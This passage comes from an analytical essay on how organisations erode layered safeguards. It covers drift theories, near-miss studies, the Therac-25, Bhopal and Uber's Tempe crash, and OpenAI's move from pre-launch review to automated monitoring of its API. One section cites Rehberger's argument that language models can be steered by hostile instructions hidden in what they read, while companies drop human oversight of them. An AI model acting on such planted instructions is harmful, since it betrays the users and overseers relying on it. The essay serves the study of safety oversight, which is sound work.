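Each of these checks could have prevented the shooting, but the practices that weakened them had often caused no trouble on ordinary days. Army and Air Force crews rarely had to coordinate closely, so nobody noticed how far apart their practices had moved. One warning came six months earlier, when helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots, but nothing changed until after the accident.

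Leveson and colleagues disagree with Snook on several points. Snook attributes the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal that separated the two controllers, but the crews normally did not hand helicopters over even when the controllers sat side by side. This strengthens the case for drift, because it suggests a habit rather than a one-day fault. However, people in authority had approved some of the changes, even in this standard example of unrecorded drift. The exemption from the fighter sweep was official, and the commander had been told that staying on the outer radio frequency was a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios.

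### Rasmussen: pressure towards the boundary

Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, was more interested in why so many departures from the rules point in the same direction than in any particular departure. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes work as taking place in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes broke; beyond the second, the work is more than people can bear; and beyond the third, operation is no longer safe.

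Within this space people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Two pressures give these variations an overall direction. Management demands efficiency, which pushes work away from the economic boundary, and workers look for easier methods, which pushes it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move work towards the boundary of safe operation, which is often hard to see. Safety campaigns counter these pressures only while somebody keeps the campaigns going.

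Rasmussen's most important point for layered safeguards is that weakening one of several defences has no immediate visible effect, so people who take a shortcut see the savings at once but no harm. Whether the shortcut is safe also depends on what others have done to the remaining defences, which someone in another department may have no way of finding out. Rasmussen concludes that under strong pressure to cut costs, "the defences are likely to degenerate systematically through time".

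Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. A shipyard had added equipment, trucks carried excess loads, and staff accepted too many passengers. The company moved the ship to a route where it had to dock differently. It also put the crew under time pressure. People in separate departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to do their job efficiently. Rasmussen argues that court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters show the same migration rather than a coincidence of independent failures.

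Rasmussen therefore doubts some common remedies. Punishing whoever made the final mistake does little good, because another ordinary variation would have set off the accident later. A wider safety margin may not last, since people adapt to it and use up the extra room. He prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. For a company with many layers, this suggests that adding another layer can encourage everyone else to relax, unless the company also tracks how much protection remains.

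Sidney Dekker extended the idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). According to the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, Dekker thinks drift can occur even when nobody breaks a rule or feels much pressure. People make small, sensible choices given what they know, and those choices interact in ways no one can foresee. Rasmussen treats the boundary of safety as real but poorly marked, whereas Dekker thinks it moves and that people may be unable to locate it until the system fails. He therefore emphasises being able to recover from failure more than marking the boundary. That is a reasonable response to complexity, but it makes his version harder to test.

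### Experiments on near misses

All three accounts assume that people take survival as evidence of safety. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this assumption directly in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one who failed.

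In further experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on or wait when bad weather threatened its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about past near misses. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, gives the figures for one version, in which the forecast was a 95 per cent chance of a severe sandstorm, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Three-quarters of the people who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

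Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information felt less at risk but did not necessarily think failure any less likely. That doesn't fit well with the explanation that they had lowered their estimate of the risk after a run of safe outcomes, which a careful person should sometimes do. If the same thing happens in companies, managers may agree on a stack's estimated failure rate and still disagree about removing a layer, because some of them have got used to the risk.

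The effect of a near miss also depends on how people interpret it. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told participants about a coming hurricane. Those who had heard about an earlier near miss with no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard nothing or those whose near miss came with a vivid reminder of danger. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the reassuring kind "resilient" and the alarming kind "vulnerable". A report that a backup classifier caught an attack could be either kind, because one manager might read it as proof that the stack works while another reads it as proof that the main classifier doesn't work.

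These decisions were mostly about imaginary storms and spacecraft, though some students were paid according to their choices. Evidence from real life is mixed. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped floods by luck tended to let their insurance lapse. But Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who faced a second hurricane shortly after one had missed them. Needless evacuations for the first storm had only a minor influence on whether people left for the second. A lucky escape can make people complacent, but it is one influence among several.

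### What each account predicts about safeguards

The accounts suggest different places to look when a company's safeguards grow weaker.

| Account | How a layer is likely to go | Where the evidence would be | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | Reviewers accept one exception after another | Waivers, minutes and revised standards | Staff knew they were breaking the standard, or never reviewed it |
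| Snook | One team drops a step that gets in its way | A gap between the manual and the work | Teams kept to the manual, or knew how others had changed |
| Rasmussen | Several departments economise separately | Budgets, staffing and schedules | Layers weakened just as fast without pressure |
| Dekker | Sensible choices interact unexpectedly | Perhaps nowhere until afterwards | Hard to specify |

Challenger fits Vaughan's row well, since NASA repeatedly classified, reviewed and waived the problem in writing. The handovers that never took place over Iraq fit Snook's, though the exemption and the briefing to the commander would fit Vaughan's better. Rasmussen's pressures appear in both cases. NASA had cut its safety staff while flying more often. The AWACS crew had done one simulator session instead of the required two, at a time of shrinking budgets and heavy workloads. But cost pressure mattered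 most where the danger was ambiguous. Vaughan notes that NASA halted flights to repair problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct.

An AI developer could lose layers in all of these ways. Vaughan's process might lead a committee to approve a higher classifier threshold because the last increase caused no known harm. Snook's might lead reviewers to habitually clear flagged conversations after reading only the first few lines. Rasmussen would expect both processes to speed up before a launch or during cost-cutting.

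The remedy depends on which kind of drift is happening. *Change control*, a rule that nobody may alter a safeguard without a recorded review of the risk, can expose formal loosening if the people reviewing each proposal compare it with the original safeguards, not just the latest version. It does little about reviewers who rush their checks, because nobody has proposed a change. To find that kind of drift, someone has to watch the work or feed the system test cases with known answers. Neither method will show managers that several teams are cutting back on checks at once unless one person looks at all the layers together.

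### Objections and replies

Critics of drift theories point out that investigators work backwards from disasters. They know which decisions mattered, so they can pick out a line of small departures that leads to the accident and ignore those that led nowhere. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes Dekker himself writing in 2004 that as many procedural deviations may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, thinks drift is normally towards success, because people gradually learn to handle situations that the rules didn't anticipate.

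Vaughan partly addresses the problem of hindsight. She reconstructed what engineers knew at each launch and found that the warnings looked much less clear at the time. That guards against blaming people for what they could not have known. It doesn't show how often organisations with similar records of accepted damage avoid disaster, because she chose NASA after its shuttle had exploded. To estimate how dangerous drift is, researchers would need to sample organisations before anyone knew the outcome and measure how far each had departed from its rules. Few have done so, and the Black Hawk case shows how difficult it would be. Investigators identified over 130 mistakes there, but nobody knows how many similar mistakes people made in a routine week.

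A related complaint is that drift theories can explain any result. Their defenders can say that a company that relaxed its rules crossed the boundary if it had an accident, and hasn't reached it yet if it didn't. This is a serious problem for Dekker's version, because nobody can locate the boundary beforehand. Rasmussen's is easier to test, because it implies that safeguards should weaken faster under stronger pressure. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces his drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the model is coherent. But the simulation is built on his assumptions, so it can't show that real organisations behave that way.

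The strongest contrary evidence comes from organisations that do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. From the 1980s, researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which they called high-reliability organisations. Staff there tended to treat small failures as warnings and to defer to whoever knew most about a problem, whatever their rank. Vaughan later studied air traffic control for *Dead Reckoning* (2021), and Vaughan (2024) describes air traffic control as her "negative case", a system that mostly gets it right. Drift is not inevitable, and an organisation that keeps changing its practices may be learning rather than drifting.

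Defenders of drift theory can answer that these organisations work hard to resist drift, as Rasmussen's idea of a counter-pressure implies. That is fair, but it means the result depends on the strength of the opposing pressures, which are difficult to measure in advance. It also suggests that protection lasts only while people maintain it. After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety office but never gave it the direct authority over safety that the Presidential Commission had called for. The Columbia board found that some of the improvements NASA did make had not lasted, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress.

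The case studies are still useful because they show that careful people can dismantle good protection through steps that seem reasonable to them. But they don't measure how often this happens, and a company that relaxes a rule isn't necessarily drifting towards an accident.

### Rehberger: drift in the use of AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay of December 2025. Willison (2025) quotes its main argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Language models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker has hidden hostile ones in the material a model reads. Yet companies increasingly let a model's output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful or skip human oversight altogether. Rehberger thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

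This closely resembles Dillon and Tinsley's finding, and it has the same weakness as a short run of safe trials, because the attacks may not have started yet. But the essay argues by analogy and doesn't measure how quickly companies reduce supervision. It also stretches Vaughan's concept, because NASA had a written standard for its O-rings and formally accepted each departure from it, whereas many companies that use AI agents never set a standard for how far to trust them.

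Rehberger writes mainly about growing reliance on an unreliable component, which differs from removing a layer. Suppose a company lets an agent draft customer refunds, and later lets it issue them. The company keeps the same filters and human approval, but if they fail, it now loses money instead of getting a bad draft. If it then drops the approval because the refunds have all been correct, it has also removed a layer.

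## Three accidents that followed the removal of backup layers

A company that drops human approval because every refund so far has been correct is crediting the agent with a record that may be due to the people checking its work. Engineers can make the same mistake about machines. In three well-documented accidents, involving a radiation machine, a chemical plant and a self-driving car, companies had left out or switched off backup layers, and the remaining layers did not prevent the harm.

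### The Therac-25 (1985 to 1987)

The Therac-25 was a cancer-treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account and draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was no official inquiry, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

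The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it used a beam about 100 times as strong, which had to hit a target and pass through a filter that absorbed much of its energy. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the beam could reach the patient at nearly full strength.

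The previous model, the Therac-20, had three kinds of protection against this. Its software set up the treatment, separate electronic circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks kept the machine from operating in an unsafe state. AECL and a French partner had adapted the Therac-20 from an older machine that worked without a computer, so the computer was only a convenience.

AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of the older hardware protection. Some interlocks still cut the power after a hardware fault, but software now did most of the checking that the turntable and beam matched. AECL therefore removed the backups in a single design decision, rather than one at a time. Leveson and Turner don't quote AECL's reasons, but they describe a wider trend of companies deciding that hardware backups are not worth the expense, or trusting software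 more than hardware.

AECL left programming errors out of its March 1983 safety analysis, on the grounds that testing on a simulator and use in the field had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

The software's weakness became clear in March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. One part of the program moved the turntable to match the correction. Another part had already finished reading the prescription and kept the settings for the X-ray beam, and no check compared those settings with the turntable's position.

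The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also wrongly indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation, because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she couldn't tell that the patient was trying to get up. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. In April the same sequence of keystrokes caused a second fatal overdose.

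The operator was the last safeguard, and the machine had given her false information. In an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous July, another operator had pressed the same key repeatedly while the display indicated that the patient had received no dose.

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, investigated whether the older Therac-20 had the same fault. Ever since his centre acquired its Therac-20, the machine's fuses and circuit breakers had tripped sometimes three times a week when a new class of students began using it, and then not at all for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen triggered the same software bug. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

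The interlocks had therefore been preventing possible overdoses, but each time they worked, the people using the machine saw what looked like an electrical fault. The Therac-20's clean record showed that its software and hardware were safe together, but it was little evidence of the safety of the software alone, which was the part AECL reused. Leveson and Turner conclude that software with a long record of safe use in one system can be dangerous in another.

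It's less clear how far AECL consciously relied on that record. Its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. But the Therac-25 had been on sale for only a few months when the safety analysis cited field experience, so some of that experience probably came from older machines.

AECL also missed several chances to add a backup. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a faulty switch, although it couldn't reproduce the failure. It modified the switch assembly and related software, and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. A consultant and the Canadian regulator both asked for a separate device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL didn't install one then. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns that December, the hospital discounted an overdose partly because of AECL's safety claim.

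A second patient at Yakima received an overdose in January 1987 because of a different software fault. The US Food and Drug Administration then told AECL that fixing individual bugs was not enough and that the turntable needed a hardware interlock. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's eventual changes included the position sensor and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

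### Bhopal (1984)

In the early hours of 3 December 1984, a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tonnes of toxic vapour, including methyl isocyanate (MIC). Water had entered the tank and started a runaway reaction. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and some unofficial estimates above 16,000.

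The plant had three main systems for controlling such a reaction or dealing with the gas. The table lists each system's purpose, as described in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, and its state that night.

| Layer | Purpose | State on the night | Why it was out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration unit | Keep the MIC cold, so that any reaction would be slow | Not in service; tank at 15–20 °C instead of about 0 °C | To save money, according to critics |
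| Gas scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with a caustic liquid | On standby since 23 October | MIC production had stopped |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Not in service | Maintenance |

The temperatures, the scrubber's date and the reason for the flare's absence come from Union Carbide's own report, as quoted in *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, a page on a campaign website. The campaigners are hostile to the company, but IChemE also lists all three systems as out of service. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reports the same, and that a water curtain was unavailable too.

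The decision about the scrubber is the easiest to understand, because with production stopped the plant would normally have had much less waste gas to treat. But the plant still held 183,000 pounds (about 83 tonnes) of MIC, so a large release was still possible. The scrubber's absence would have mattered less with a cold tank and a working flare, just as a running scrubber would have partly made up for the missing flare.

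The last layer to operate was the tank's pressure relief system. It let gas out before the pressure could burst the tank, but because the scrubber and flare were out of use, the gas went into the air above crowded neighbourhoods.

Union Carbide and its critics mainly disagreed about how the water got into the tank. In March 1985 the company's investigators blamed water for the reaction but said they had been unable to interview the people involved promptly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. By December the company was suggesting sabotage. Kalelkar (1988) set out that case in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, drawing on a study that Union Carbide had commissioned. The study concluded that a disgruntled worker had connected a hose directly to the tank.

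The rival explanation is that water leaked into the tank while workers were washing out pipes. Sceptics reply that the water pressure was too low and that closed valves would have blocked the water. They add that investigators found no water in the connecting pipe when they drilled into it two months later. But the heat of the reaction could have driven the water out, and nobody knows exactly which valves workers had opened.

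Indian officials rejected the sabotage theory. The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* reported that the government hoped to prove that Union Carbide had left out safety features at Bhopal that it had installed at its West Virginia plant. Lawyers for the state of Madhya Pradesh also said the company stored dangerously large quantities of the gas.

The sabotage dispute matters for deciding who was to blame, but it doesn't change the condition of the three layers. They were meant to limit the effects of a reaction however it began.

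It is harder to know how much they would have helped. The National Research Council notes that the caustic liquid in the scrubber was warm the next morning, which suggests that it had neutralised some of the gas even while on standby, but doesn't show whether a fully working scrubber could have neutralised 40 tonnes. The evidence for refrigeration is stronger, since Union Carbide's report acknowledges that the contents of a colder tank would have reacted more slowly, giving people considerably more time.

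### Uber's self-driving car in Tempe (2018)

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the fullest account.

The car was a Volvo whose standard equipment could warn a driver of a collision and brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber added its own driving system, and the Volvo features switched off whenever that system was in control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

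Uber's system could brake in an emergency, but Uber had limited this ability in two ways because it worried about false alarms. When avoiding a collision would take hard braking, the system first waited one second. During that time, the system could check whether the danger was real, or the human operator could take over, but the system gave the operator no warning. After the delay, it braked hard only if it calculated that this would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

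Uber's test cars originally carried two employees. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber moved to a single operator. It said that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. But the tablet couldn't watch the road or help keep the driver attentive, as a second person could. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road occasionally to use it.

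Supervisors could check on operators through an in-car camera but rarely watched the recordings. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on using phones. The operator in the Tempe crash was not among them. On the night of the crash, her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip.

The car's data and video show how little time remained when the system recognised the danger:

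| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system first detected the woman, but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switched among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier movements at each change |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began the one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
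| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |
| 0 | The car hit the woman at about 39 miles per hour |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect such people, so the company knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to deal with it.

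The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also found that Uber had done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the system driving. Her lapse was serious but predictable, because this layer depended on one person watching a machine that usually worked.

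Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and it assumed in the simulation that the car's sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

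Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had put back most of what was missing:

- It moved its radar to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should control the brakes. Volvo's warning and braking systems could then stay on.
- It removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when the car could only reduce the force of a collision.
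- It returned to two employees per car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.
- It set up a separate safety department and initially limited testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. That is encouraging, but it may not hold at 45 miles per hour, the speed at which the company had previously tested. The radar conflict was a real technical problem, but Uber and Volvo solved it within nine months once they had a strong enough reason.

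### Which layers seemed redundant

The Therac-25 comes closest to a case where one layer made another look unnecessary. AECL relied on software to do what the hardware interlocks had done, and overlooked that the interlocks had also protected patients from software errors.

Uber's removal of the second employee was a partial example. The tablet made the recording job largely redundant, but Uber judged the position by its official duties, which didn't include the employee's role as a safeguard. The company also wanted to run more cars, so it might have made the change even if it had recognised the loss.

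The other layers were removed for different reasons. Volvo's brakes were incompatible with Uber's system, and the flare was under maintenance. The plant put the scrubber on standby because production had stopped, rather than because another layer could do its work. If critics are right, the plant shut off the refrigeration unit to save money. Managers can therefore remove a layer they know is useful, so asking only whether a layer is redundant would miss many of the removals in these cases.

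The people making these decisions may also not have noticed how they were connected. At Tempe, the loss of Volvo's automatic braking, the one-second delay and the limit on emergency braking all made the operator more important. Uber then removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and rarely checked whether she was watching the road. At Bhopal, taking the flare out of service for maintenance might have been reasonable with the other systems running, but with the scrubber on standby, it removed another means of destroying the gas.

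### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Investigators studied these three cases, like Challenger and the Black Hawk shooting, because they ended in disaster. Nobody had a reason to study a radiation machine that worked safely without its interlocks until a hospital replaced it.

Suppose that three companies had accidents after removing a backup. The accident rate would be 50 per cent if only six companies had removed one, but 0.3 per cent if 1,000 had. The three accident reports would be the same in either case. To judge the removals, a reader would also need the accident rate among companies that kept their backups, because some of them would have had accidents too.

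Many removals have probably caused no known disaster. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that software still often replaces hardware backups in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Some of those replacements may be sound, but others may have avoided accidents only by luck, as the Tempe operator did earlier on the trip that ended in the crash, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

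The cases are better evidence about whether a particular layer would have mattered in a particular accident. The Therac-20 is the most convincing comparison because it had the same bug as the Therac-25, kept its protective circuits and injured nobody. For Tempe, the evidence comes from Volvo's simulations and Thatcham's test. Bhopal has no comparison as close as these, so it is hard to say how many lives the missing layers would have saved.

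## Access limits and pre-launch review: OpenAI's API from 2020 to today

Companies also remove layers without any known disaster following. One of the better-documented examples is OpenAI's API, the service through which outside developers build products on its models. In 2021 and 2022 OpenAI dropped two of its main checks on who could use the API and for what. It gave reasons for both decisions, and has since added narrower checks on both access and use.

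### The controls of 2020

OpenAI launched the API in June 2020 to sell access to GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text a developer gave it. It was a private beta, so developers had to apply and wait for admission. OpenAI (2020) said it couldn't anticipate every consequence of the technology and considered an API safer than publishing the model, because it could restrict access later if people found harmful uses.

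Admission only let a developer experiment. Before an application could go live, it had to pass a "mandatory production review". Reviewers asked who would use it, how risky it was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They also examined closely how open-ended it was, because an app that writes anything on request can also write spam. According to Packt's *Going live*, a guide for developers, an app counted as live once it served more than five people, and developers who launched without approval could lose access.

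On its review form, OpenAI asked developers for a short video of their app responding to several inputs, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate one. It also asked what precautions they had taken, and suggested rate limits, content filters, human reviewers and monitoring. Developers without a filter therefore had a reason to add one before applying. OpenAI typically replied within two business days.

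Each app also had a quota, a cap on how much text it could generate, and developers had to ask for more. Jason Rohrer asked for a higher quota for Project December, a service that let people create their own chatbots, after a newspaper article described a man who had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that OpenAI, worried about racist and sexual chatbots, set conditions that included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused because he regarded the conversations as private, and OpenAI cut off his access to GPT-3. The controls could evidently stop an app that OpenAI thought risky, but Rohrer lost a product that adults had chosen to use.

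### Ending the waitlist

In November 2021 OpenAI opened the API to any developer in a supported country and credited its "progress with safeguards" (OpenAI, 2021). It cited newer models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, monitoring for misuse, and its ability to review applications before they went live.

Steven Adler, who joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage product safety, says in Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* that the filter was "really, really inaccurate" when he arrived. He helped adjust its thresholds and then worked on a replacement, so it may have been much better by the time OpenAI cited it. Even so, OpenAI prohibited adult content in the same announcement because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

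Ending the waitlist was a fairly small change because review was still in place. Newcomers could experiment at once, but they still needed approval to serve more than five people. The change mattered most for people who never meant to submit anything for review, such as a spammer writing messages for his own use.

### Ending the review

OpenAI ended the review in two steps, both dated in the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026). From 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval, but they still had to register. According to the registration form, they could launch immediately if they followed the rules and sent end-user IDs, codes that distinguish one user of an app from another. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration too and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. The company said the change would be "more effective at preventing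 misuse while reducing up-front friction", as quoted in a developer's forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

Most people did not learn that OpenAI had ended pre-launch review until 1 March 2023, when it released the model behind ChatGPT through the API. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists this among the changes of the previous six months, "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring". In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models by default*, a spokesperson said OpenAI was comfortable with the change because "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process" and because its monitoring had "significantly improved" over the past year.

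Pre-launch review was part of the case for ending the waitlist in 2021, and a year later OpenAI dropped review because monitoring had improved. Someone who had accepted the end of the waitlist because reviewers would still check each app might have objected to the two changes together. In its later announcements, OpenAI doesn't discuss whether ending the waitlist still made sense without review.

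Removing the waitlist and then review was reasonable if monitoring had improved enough to replace both. In that case, OpenAI did not commit the fallacy of inferring that all layers can be removed together because each can be removed individually. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published while review was still in force, OpenAI wrote that it had ended the waitlist after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. On that account, it already relied mainly on monitoring and only a little on review. But OpenAI said only that monitoring had improved, not how much misuse it caught or how quickly.

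### What a high approval rate shows

If reviewers approved nearly every app, then most of the waiting fell on developers whose products were acceptable. The approval rate is good evidence of that burden, but much weaker evidence of how useful the review was.

The approval rate can understate the effect of pre-launch review if developers change their apps to get approved. Suppose developers submit 1,000 apps and reviewers eventually approve 950. If 200 of the approved apps added a filter or dropped a risky feature to get through, review improved or stopped 250 apps, not just the 50 it rejected. Some developers probably did make such changes. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples*, a forum thread started by a developer called jkane, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company wanted to help people get approved and that, when it turned down a request, it tried to give feedback so that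 the developer could amend the product. An app that failed in May and passed in June might then count as an approval.

Review may also have deterred some developers from applying. Stadium bag searches find few knives partly because people who expect to be searched leave their knives at home. The approval rate doesn't count developers who read the rules and decided not to apply, and there may have been many of them or hardly any.

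A useless review would probably also have a high approval rate. OpenAI's spokesperson told TechCrunch that developers had waited for approval of "their app idea in concept", so a dishonest developer could describe a harmless product and build a different one. If most bad applicants did that, ending the review removed little protection. The rate also counts every refusal equally, although one app built for fraud could do more harm than dozens that make crude jokes.

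To separate these possibilities, OpenAI could have compared developers' first submissions with what they eventually launched. It could also have let a random selection of low-risk apps launch without waiting for approval, and checked whether they broke the rules more often than the others. The October 2022 arrangement was close to such a trial, since developers still described their apps but no longer waited for an answer. But it lasted only fifteen days, which was too short to learn much, and OpenAI's announcements report no such comparison.

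OpenAI did test another safeguard. It had limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because it feared that propagandists would generate long misleading articles. OpenAI then ran a pilot study of longer texts with a small number of customers, and found that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. It came to suspect that short posts that amplify misleading content were the greater risk. The company published no figures, and the customers in a pilot may be better behaved than most. Still, this is better support for loosening a layer than an approval rate, because OpenAI looked at what happened without the restriction. (It hasn't given up on the idea entirely, since OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still advises developers to limit outputs.)

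### The case for OpenAI's choices

By March 2021, developers had built more than 300 apps on GPT-3, which together produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. Reviewing every app by hand takes more staff as the number of apps grows, while software can scan far more traffic without a matching increase in reviewers. TechCrunch notes that OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it was under pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment.

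Waiting for review was also a burden. OpenAI's form promised a quick answer, but a developer in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* recalled long delays. Others there welcomed the faster system, though one worried about spending months on an app only to learn after launch that it broke a rule. Some developers remain unhappy where OpenAI still reviews apps before publishing them. One complains in *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* of four rejections, each after a wait of one to two weeks.

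GPT-3 was also a weak model by later standards. OpenAI found that some kinds of misuse were more common than it had expected, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. These uses are harmful but much less dangerous than a cyberattack, and they are hard to predict from a description of an app. Monitoring is better suited to them because it examines what people do with the app. It can also catch a developer who lied to the reviewers.

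Monitoring usually finds misuse after it has started, and it works less well if OpenAI can't tell an app's users apart. The 2022 registration form made end-user IDs a condition of launching, but OpenAI now only recommends similar codes, called safety identifiers. Such codes help the monitoring that OpenAI relied on when it ended pre-launch review. Better detection may have made them less important, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

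Competitors made strict review harder to justify. In undated usage guidelines, AI21, a rival developer, let customers launch apps that followed its rules "without any additional approval". Someone OpenAI turned away might have gone there instead. Adler told Cognitive Revolution that if another developer allowed a use without some guardrail, that was a "meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. He considers the argument reasonable in a single case, since the added harm is small if the same service is available elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' looser rules to justify loosening its own, and all of them may end up with weaker safeguards than any would have chosen alone.

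### Quotas and rate limits

OpenAI kept its usage limits but changed how customers get higher ones. In the review years, developers submitted a request. By September 2025 the limits depended on payment. Willison (2025) reports that customers reached OpenAI's top tier after spending $1,000 and Anthropic's after spending $400. As of late 2026, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, customers move up automatically as they buy credit, and a total of $500 is enough for the top tier, which permits up to $200,000 of use a month.

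Requiring payment discourages casual abuse, but OpenAI still doesn't learn from it what a customer intends to do. The top tier's limit of 40 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute on OpenAI's leading models would also hardly slow down a spammer. The old review form illustrated its pricing with an example quota of 10 million tokens, though legitimate demand has grown enormously since then.

OpenAI has also changed how it describes the purpose of its rate limits. In 2022 it wrote that the limits were meant to curb spam and misleading content. It still lists misuse first among its reasons for having them, but its example is now an attacker who floods the API with requests to overload it. The limits have become mainly a way to share computing capacity and protect the service, which makes them a weaker safeguard against harmful content.

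### Identity checks and trusted access

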